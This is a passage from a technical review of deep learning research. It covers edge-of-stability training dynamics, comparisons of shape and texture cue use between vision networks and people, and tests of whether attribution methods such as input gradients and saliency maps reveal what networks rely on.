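This formula has the same form as α × ‖β‖, the size of a strong feature times the length of the weights that the task requires. Any strong direction in the inputs is sufficient if the labels are hard enough to fit, even if they don't conflict. Yoo and colleagues use squared error, so their result agrees with the one-weight calculation. The result suggests that opposing signals are one source of progressive sharpening rather than a general explanation of it.

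### Adam and the largest gradients

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Adam also adjusts the step for each weight based on the size of that weight's recent gradients. Rosenfeld and Risteski suspect that Adam works well partly because it limits the influence of opposing signals.

When a small network was trained with SGD, its weights bounced from one side of the minimum to the other along the sharpest direction. With Adam, the weights moved smoothly along one side, and the effective step in that direction dropped sharply as they neared the minimum. In a ResNet-18, Adam also quickly reduced the network's response to sky, grass and plain colours.

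They tested the idea by changing SGD in two ways. Any weight whose gradient exceeded a threshold took a step of fixed size, and the most recent gradient counted for less than usual. On two larger ResNets, this method performed as well as Adam. More than 70% of the weights were usually below the threshold, but it made no visible difference whether their step size was 0.0001, 1,000 or zero. The method also matched Adam early in GPT-2's training.

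At any step, most of the progress in the ResNets came from a minority of weights with large gradients. The experiment does not show what made those gradients large, because the modified method would help in the same way if something other than opposing signals had caused them.

### A test that changes only the step size

The evidence so far is mostly observations that the loss on certain groups of images swings when the overall loss does. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can show cause and effect. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared error and a step size of 0.01. The training images included four groups of 50 that they had defined in advance from the pixels and labels.

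Kwag and colleagues split the training run in two when the sharpness first reached the limit of 200. One branch kept the same step size and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved it to 0.005, which raised the limit to 400, so that branch left the edge until its sharpness reached 400. The branches had the same data and the same weights at the split, so any later difference between them came from the step size. They compared the branches at equal values of step size times number of steps, because smaller steps make slower progress.

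| Group | How Kwag and colleagues made it | Alignment with the sharpest direction | Branch with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | Typical images moved far away from the other class's average, with correct labels | 0.68 | Original step size |
| Mislabelled images | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.47 | Original step size |
| Borderline images | Images whose nearest neighbours are an even mix of cars and trucks | 0.09 | Halved step size |
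| Typical images | Images close to their class's average, with correct labels | 0.02 | Halved step size |

Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between a group's gradient and the sharpest direction, measured soon after the split. Staying at the edge of stability helped the two groups with high alignment and held back the other two.

In Kwag and colleagues' explanation, training at the edge of stability moves the weights towards lower sharpness as well as lower loss. A group gains if the changes that lower the sharpness also lower its own loss. They calculated each group's gain directly from how the sharpness changes with the weights. The group with the largest calculated gain also had the highest alignment at 77% of the points they checked, compared with 25% expected by chance.

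Two further experiments tested what a group needs in order to gain. The squared strength of its pull along the sharpest direction is

(length of the group's gradient)² × alignment

so either factor can remove the pull. To remove the alignment, they moved each of the shifted images just as far as before, but in its own random direction. The pull of the group fell by a factor of about ten and most of its advantage disappeared. Being unusual is therefore not enough. The images have to be unusual in the same way, so that their gradients add up.

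The researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy to shrink the gradient. The network soon labelled the shifted images correctly and with confidence, so the gradients from those images almost vanished even though the alignment stayed high. The mislabelled images kept producing large gradients and became the only group to gain from staying at the edge.

The labels of the shifted images do not conflict, because the shift moves each image away from the other class and so always indicates the right answer. The mislabelled images have labels that conflict with those of the typical images they resemble. Under squared error, a strong feature could dominate without conflicting labels, while under cross-entropy the group with conflicting labels had the advantage. The one-weight calculation gives the same pattern. Most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy, which is more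 favourable to Rosenfeld and Risteski's view.

### Natural images, more classes and larger models

The shifted images are artificial, and some of their pixel values lie outside the range of a real image, so Kwag and colleagues also measured all 10,000 unshifted training images individually. While the sharpness was still rising, an image's distance from its class average had almost no relation to its alignment with the sharpest direction (rank correlation −0.11). At the edge of stability, the correlation was 0.39. Unusual natural images therefore tend to have more influence at that stage, but distance from the average leaves most of the variation unexplained. Later in training, the relation reversed, and typical images were more aligned.

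Which group gains the most also depends on the task and the network. In telling cats from dogs, the borderline images were the furthest from their class averages and gained the most. Shifting the artificial images more than three times as far made them gain the most again. In a ResNet trained on cars and trucks, the mislabelled images gained the most even with squared error.

The effect weakened as Kwag and colleagues added classes. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, the shifted images gained from staying at the edge and every other group lost. With five or ten classes, every group did better with the halved step size. They propose that several sharp directions compete when there are more classes, and that the network has already learned the shifted images by the time it reaches the edge. That is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it by tracking several directions at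 once. For now, the clearest causal evidence comes from problems with two or three classes.

Evidence also suggests that the sharpest directions contribute little to lowering the loss. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) splits each update into the part along the few sharpest directions and the rest. Partway through training, keeping only the sharp part stopped the training loss from falling, while keeping only the rest gave the same training loss as ordinary SGD. *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of the sharp part mainly affected how stable training was, while changing the size of the rest affected its speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same division when several copies of a network train separately and periodically average their weights.

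If opposing signals produce the sharpest directions, as Rosenfeld and Risteski argue, then these signals mainly limit the step size, and most of the learning happens in other directions. This is compatible with their experiment on large gradients, because each direction combines many weights and a weight with a large gradient can contribute to several directions. It is also compatible with the results of Kwag and colleagues, because two runs can have similar average losses and still differ in which examples the network has learned.

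When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a VGG-11 on random batches of 128 images, the paired groups still swung much more than a random group of the same size, but they did not swap at every step, and sometimes both moved the same way. A batch may contain many planes against the sky and few birds, or the reverse. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that the ordinary sharpness levels off below 2/η in SGD, while the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η.

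They also point out that the loss in SGD can oscillate because the batches differ, even where it is nearly flat, so oscillation alone is weak evidence that a network is at the edge of stability. Their test is to increase the step size. If sampling noise causes the oscillations, they get somewhat larger and settle again, but if curvature causes them, the weights are thrown far from where they were.

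Something like the edge of stability also occurs in language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) tracked OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights. After an early drop, the model's sharpness, estimated by a method that needs less computation, rose throughout the two stages of training measured. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 787 million weights and found the edge to be common but not universal. It disappeared when the step size became small enough, as often happens late in training, or when the batches were too small. These measurements do not show whether particular content in the text, such as rare words, causes the instability.

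### Whether the features mean anything to people

Most of the opposing signals that Rosenfeld and Risteski describe are easy to perceive and name. Whether people would accept them as reasons depends on the question. Blue sky is a poor reason for any label. Wheels are a poor reason for choosing between a car and a truck, which is where the labels conflict. Similarly, a colon is a good reason to expect either "the" or a new line, but it doesn't help much in predicting which.

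Sorting images by eye favours features that people recognise, and Rosenfeld and Risteski do not formally define a feature or an outlier. They printed the unsorted images for several networks so that readers could judge the groups, and they consider the groupings immediately apparent, "even if not totally objective". They also suggest grouping examples automatically by how their losses change together during training, which would find groups whether or not their members look alike.

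One of their experiments suggests that some groups would be hard to find by eye. They trained a small network to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, none of which was unusual in the ordinary sense. Even so, the loss on one group of points rose when the loss on another fell. One group was a narrow interval of inputs somewhere between −1 and −0.5, and the other was the points on either side of it. A person can describe that interval but would have no reason to single it out, because what the points share is a strong response inside the network.

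Kwag and colleagues defined their groups with a formula before training began, so they did not have to sort images by eye. The influential features they found are also less familiar than sky or wheels. The shifted images are all changed in the direction of the difference between the average car and the average truck, a pattern of pixels that has no everyday name. A person looking at a mislabelled image would see an ordinary truck and conclude that the label was wrong.

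## The view that networks and people mostly use the same cues

On ordinary photographs, networks and people usually give the same answer, and the simplest explanation is that they usually rely on the same cues. Much of the evidence for the other views comes from unusual inputs, such as perturbed photographs, images that join a digit to a truck, and X-rays filtered until nobody can read them. Proponents of this view accept those results but attribute much of the reported gap between networks and people to how researchers tested for it.

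### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) produced the best-known evidence of a general gap between the cues networks and people use, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another. In their example, a cat has the wrinkled skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

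People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which ignores any answer that matches neither cue. People's shape bias was 95.9%. The ResNet-50's was 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

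"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" suggests that networks favour texture because small patches are nearly enough to solve the training task. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. To make texture useless, the researchers repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to favour texture.

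### Objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict pictures:

- The "texture" also contains colour and pieces of shape. In a boat with the texture of a chair, parts of chairs are still visible.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every location therefore receives more evidence for the texture's category.
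- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

They also argue that the test doesn't measure which cue a network depends on most in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet losing shape could harm its predictions on an ordinary photograph more than losing texture would.

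Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not tell what the textures were. They asked 88 people to identify cues from the pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. Convolutional networks also often failed to recognise the cues. With all ImageNet labels available, they predicted the shape's category for 4% of the pictures on average and the texture's category for 21%, so most of their predictions matched neither. The shape-bias score does not reflect this, because it is the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

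### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead used ordinary photographs to measure reliance on shape, texture and colour. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up an object's overall outline (global shape), while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts (local shape). Shuffling leaves texture mostly intact because a texture can look the same after its parts move, whereas a shape depends on exactly how its parts are arranged (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To suppress colour, they converted the image to grey.

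Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 0.2 seconds, then chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons, or pressed a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
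|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

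Losing local shape reduced accuracy the most for people and for every network. The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did, but training the same architecture with a modern recipe, which used more varied alterations of the training images and a longer schedule, removed most of the difference. CLIP, which was trained on captions, was almost indistinguishable from people on this measure. An elaborate training recipe was not always enough, since EfficientNet also had one and kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape.

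Some details of the method make the basic ResNet-50 look worse than it is. Burgert and colleagues counted its answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting its top category instead raised its score without local shape from 28% to 36%. Shuffling also creates artificial lines where patches meet. In a separate test, they drew the lines from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% when the patches were shuffled as well. The lines account for much of this loss, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines alone and 35% with the shuffle.

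### Medical and satellite images

The same architecture relied on different cues when Burgert and colleagues trained it on other kinds of image. They used five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance was 0 and accuracy on unaltered images was 1:

relative accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on original images − chance)

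With four classes, for example, chance is 25%, so a fall from 85% to 55% gives a relative accuracy of 0.5.

Networks trained on photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour harmed most of the medical networks much more. These classified images such as stained blood cells and skin lesions. It made no difference for chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks relied on texture more than the others did, and also on colour. Farmland and housing have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline, so texture is a sensible cue for recognising them.

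These results fit the idea that networks learn whichever cues suit the task, and a pathologist would be unlikely to object to a network using stain colour. However, Burgert and colleagues did not test people on the medical or satellite images, so their experiment does not show whether experts would lose accuracy in the same pattern.

### Whether shape or texture matters more

Comparing the effects of removing texture and shape is fair only if both are removed to the same degree. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

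Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well those measurements separate the 16 categories:

J = spread between the categories' averages / spread within the categories

The damage done by an alteration is then

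damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture by blurring images and shape by bending them, and varied the strength of each change. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

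This reversal also has problems. Jiang and colleagues changed both the alterations and the comparison. Their blur removes more texture than the edge-preserving filter, but it also softens edges, so lost shape may explain some of the lost accuracy. Bending an outline is gentler than cutting it into pieces. Two alterations that do equal damage to a fixed set of measurements may still remove different amounts of the information a network uses.

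Kim and colleagues built a new test from 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows only the shape or only the texture. The network scores 1 if the correct label is its first choice, ½ if it is its second, ⅓ if it is its third, and so on. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures.

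The new images are much easier to recognise, but shape and texture never conflict in them, and the researchers chose categories in which both cues were clear. A score near 0.5 therefore shows that the network can use either cue, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a newer set of cue-conflict images and again found that standard networks favoured texture, while networks trained with the help of language moved towards shape.

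Whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or texture thus depends on how researchers define and remove each cue. The table's comparison of networks with people is more reliable because both saw the same altered photographs, so it doesn't matter whether the shuffle was harsher than the filter.

### Guessing a network's answer

If networks and people share cues, people should be able to make some sense of a network's odd answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 48 synthetic patterns that AlexNet, an early image network, had labelled as familiar objects. One was a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Participants saw each pattern with two labels, the network's and a random one from another pattern, and guessed which was the network's. They were right 74% of the time, when chance was 50%. They also did better than chance on patterns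 that looked like television static, and on photographs with a small altered patch in one corner.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that the patterns do share visible features with the objects. People distinguish between looking like an object and appearing to be one. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier that must always pick a label can't make this distinction. If they are right, a network calls a golden blob a bagel partly because it has no label for things that only look like bagels.

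The agreement was weaker than their main statistic suggested. They reported, for example, that 88% of participants did better than chance when choosing among all 48 labels. Chance in that task is one correct answer in 48, so someone who agreed with the network twice counted as doing better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that even blindfolded participants would have scored 45% on this measure. They reanalysed the data and reported the average agreement instead:

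| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Static patterns, eight to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a perturbed patch | 73% | 50% |
| Perturbed 3D objects | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments with ten of the patterns, including a bright orange curve that the network labelled a volcano. When the other options were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, with chance at 25%. Average agreement fell to 28.5% when the other options shared features with the pattern. For the volcano, these were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have a glowing orange curve. The network was still more than 99% confident in its labels with these alternatives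 available. People could therefore use the colour and curve to rule out unlikely labels, but not to settle on a volcano. Agreement also depended on the pattern, and people did worse than chance when the researchers swapped in patterns from the same network categories that looked least like their labels.

### Perturbations that sway people

Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda picture, where the perturbation changes every pixel slightly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested perturbations much more like this one.

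In the most informative experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. Each version was perturbed towards a different class, and neither class matched the photograph. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their choice changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the more distorted image.

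The smallest perturbation changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. With this perturbation, participants chose the version that matched it 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The effect was statistically reliable but small, with the average participant 0.18 standard deviations above chance. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and averaged about 6 percentage points across sizes from 2 to 16.

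At the smallest perturbation size, a network that the researchers had not used to design the perturbations made the matching choice 85.3% of the time. That is about 35 percentage points above chance, compared with 2 points for people. When participants classified a single perturbed image, they made few mistakes even at the largest of these sizes. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the effect on people is much weaker, and suggest that networks' narrower training and lack of feedback connections may explain part of the difference.

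So some cues that seemed invisible to people are only very faint. This weakens the claim that networks respond to patterns people can't perceive at all, but it does little to show that people and networks give those patterns similar weight. Participants also found perturbations from a network built on self-attention, as vision transformers are, more convincing than those from a convolutional network, choosing them just over 60% of the time. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which suggests that people were responding partly to subtle changes in shape.

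### Different mistakes

Two observers who use the same cues should find the same images difficult. Error consistency measures this by comparing how often both are right or both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right on 80% of images, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree in this way on 84% of images, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily altered images, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

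People are more consistent with one another than networks are with people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for an earlier benchmark that had found this, and the result held up. The benchmark's ranking of the networks did not hold up, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Showing that one network is slightly more human than the next would therefore take more data than the benchmark offers.

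Which networks make the most human-like errors also depends on how distorted the images are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted images by how much they lowered people's accuracy, leaving out those people could not recognise at all. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mildly distorted images, while the reverse was true on severely distorted ones. Models trained on both images and language matched people's errors well in both groups. No model resembled people as closely as people resembled one another.

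Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong label each person or network chose. With mild distortion, some networks agreed with people on the wrong label nearly as often as people agreed among themselves. Similar results under mild distortion do not prove that networks and people use the same cues, because shape and texture usually go together in photographs. A network that follows one and a person who follows the other will often agree until a severe distortion separates shape from texture.

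### Whether more accurate networks are more like people

For years, networks that recognised objects better also matched people and other primates better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that this trend has stalled or reversed. One of their comparisons used recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in the responses. Networks with higher accuracy than that made worse predictions.

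Linsley and colleagues mapped the image regions that people consider important, using an online game in which players highlighted the parts of an object that would help a computer recognise it. They compared these maps with each network's input gradients. The gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched best, accounting for about half of the variation in people's maps. More accurate networks matched less well, and their gradients often highlighted backgrounds or watermarks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people on three datasets.

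Watermarks are plausible shortcuts, and networks can classify images from scattered pixels in which people see no object. But input gradients can miss pixels that decide the answer, and the adversarially trained network may have ranked first partly because this training makes gradients look more like recognisable objects. The comparison with neuron recordings avoids these problems, but it covers internal activity and does not identify the cues that decide an answer.

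The behavioural evidence is more mixed. CLIP behaved most like people when Burgert and colleagues removed cues, and models trained with language made the most consistently human-like errors in Xu and colleagues' tests. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images but made less human-like errors on mildly distorted ones. Accuracy alone predicts resemblance to people poorly, and the training signal seems to matter more. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match people's importance maps as well as the labels, the networks' gradients moved towards the regions people had highlighted, and their internal activity predicted the neurons' responses better.

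## Whether attribution methods show what a network uses

To compare people's importance maps with networks' input gradients, Linsley and colleagues had to assume that a large gradient marks content the network uses. Many attribution methods rely on the same assumption. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) restated it as a testable claim that input values with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than those with smaller ones.

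### Testing gradients by retraining

If the assumption holds, the pixels with the largest gradients should be more useful for classifying an image than the pixels with the smallest. The test, called DiffROAR, has five steps:

1. Train a network and compute the gradient of the predicted label's logit with respect to every pixel of every image.
2. Rank each image's pixels by the size of their gradients.
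3. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top k% of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep the bottom k%.
4. Train new networks of the same design on each copy, and measure their accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
5. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were the more useful ones.

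Ordinary networks gave mixed results. Small fully connected networks scored above zero on pictures of house numbers, but mostly did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero whenever k was under 40%. Adversarially trained networks did much better on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the size of the perturbations used in training.

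DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to new networks, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which they knew where the useful content was.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong place

Each image in this dataset, BlockMNIST, has two halves, one above the other. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both labels. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

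Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the square as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that a gradient can highlight places where useful content appears in other images. They call this effect feature leakage.

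A function with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose one input is the label, +1 or −1, and the other is 0, and that the label can be in either position. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

always gives the right answer. Its gradient is 1 for both inputs, including the one that is 0. The gradient is correct, because putting a signal in the empty position would change the output. It just doesn't reveal which position produced the current answer.

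A linear function has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient cannot highlight only the position that holds the signal in a particular input. A network with a hidden layer could avoid this leakage, but Shah and colleagues proved that it can persist there too. In a simplified version of BlockMNIST, an infinitely wide network can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have equal gradients at every position where the signal might appear. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the position that held the signal. Shah and colleagues left open why adversarial training has this effect.

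### Small sets of pixels that are enough

Carter and colleagues measured sufficiency instead, using the sufficient input subsets described in the first section. They search for these subsets by backward selection, which masks the least important pixels first. Masking one pixel at a time would take about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet picture of 89,401 pixels. The faster version masks 100 at a time and needs about 900 rounds.

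On CIFAR-10, three networks needed an average of 22 to 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels to stay at least 99% confident. The researchers also trained new networks on only the 5% of pixels that backward selection would mask last and, for comparison, trained others on a random 5%.

| Network | Original network, full images | Original network, selected 5% | New networks, selected 5% | New networks, random 5% |
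|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked images. Their accuracy was 19% with 5% of the pixels, 40% with 30% of them, and 68% with half. Chance was 10%, and people classify the full images with about 94% accuracy.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to stay 90% confident. Those pixels were mostly the edge of the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and sky in a picture of a traffic light. New networks trained on a selected 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on full images.

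Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. Like other shortcuts, it does not lower accuracy on an ordinary test set. They attribute it to the benchmarks, because the new networks would probably not have done so well on test images unless the pixels carried real statistical patterns.

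They recommend selecting training data more carefully, and they found two partial remedies. Averaging several networks and randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in training and testing each made the sufficient subsets larger. Deleting pixels also raised a ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### Whether masked images are a fair test

An image with 95% of its pixels masked is unlike anything the original network was trained on, so the network's behaviour on it may reveal little about how it handles whole photographs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushes predictions towards unrelated classes. This made explanations from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked copies, indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*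 (2026) describes the same problem for SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

This objection applies especially to backward selection because it searches for masked images that the network is confident about. Like an adversarial attack, it may find a strange input that happens to suit one network. As described in the first section, a second ResNet18 correctly classified only about a quarter of the images masked for the first.

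Retraining partly addresses the objection, because the new networks were trained only on masked images and the masked test images therefore resembled their training data. But retraining creates another problem, because the choice of which pixels are masked can reveal the label.

Removing pixels from an image can itself reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which the label is the side of the picture an object is on. If an attribution method removes the object, a new network can still infer the label from the position of the hole. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. Its accuracy was almost 80% with masks from one method, compared with 85% on full images. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a network trained to select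 features can encode its prediction in its choice of a single feature, whatever that feature's value.

This probably affected the retraining results in the table. Backward selection chooses pixels using the original network's answer. Carter and colleagues report that new ResNet20s reached 94.9% accuracy on pixels selected by a ResNet18, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet20 trained on full images. Deleting 95% of a picture adds no information about the object, so the choice of pixels most likely revealed some of the ResNet18's answers.

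The random pixels are better evidence, because a random choice of pixels can't itself reveal the label. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels were right about half the time on CIFAR-10, and Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a random 10%, so scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the label. This supports attributing part of the cause to the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a network relies on scattered pixels when the whole object is visible. The networks trained on the selected 5% classified only 21% to 42% of full CIFAR-10 images correctly, so what they learned was a poor substitute for what the original networks had learned.

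The location of the sufficient pixels also depends on the search algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the faster algorithm selected pixels at the edges of images more often than the slower one did. Carter and colleagues found many of Inception's sufficient pixels along the borders of ImageNet images and took this as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds, but their use of the faster algorithm may explain part of the pattern.

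One better way to remove content is to leave patches out of a vision transformer's input, which *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found greatly reduced the bias. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains networks on images with missing patches from the start, then deletes one patch at a time and checks whether the drops in the output match the attribution scores.

Rong and colleagues filled the gaps left by removed pixels with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour, the two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.01). Among the four variants plotted, the same method was best in one ranking and worst in the other. With the noisy average, the correlation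 was 0.61.

### Maps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are randomised. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

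Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which is untrained and does not use the network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the signs of its scores were unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so shapes from the image appear in the map. A person judging the map by eye could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

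Sarpong and Commey point out that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Plain gradients passed them and still did worse than a random ranking for ResNets on DiffROAR. A failure can also depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

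Newer methods vary too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that randomising the last three layers of an image network greatly changed the maps from two of its new methods but hardly changed those from a third.

The problem also affects analyses of a network's internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a language model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised network to show how much of a finding depends on training.

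*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoder features can get high automated interpretability scores even when they come from random language models. The features of a trained model may still contain more information, but an average score of this kind can't establish that.

### What common methods cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the mathematical limits of methods with two properties that researchers often treat as advantages. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

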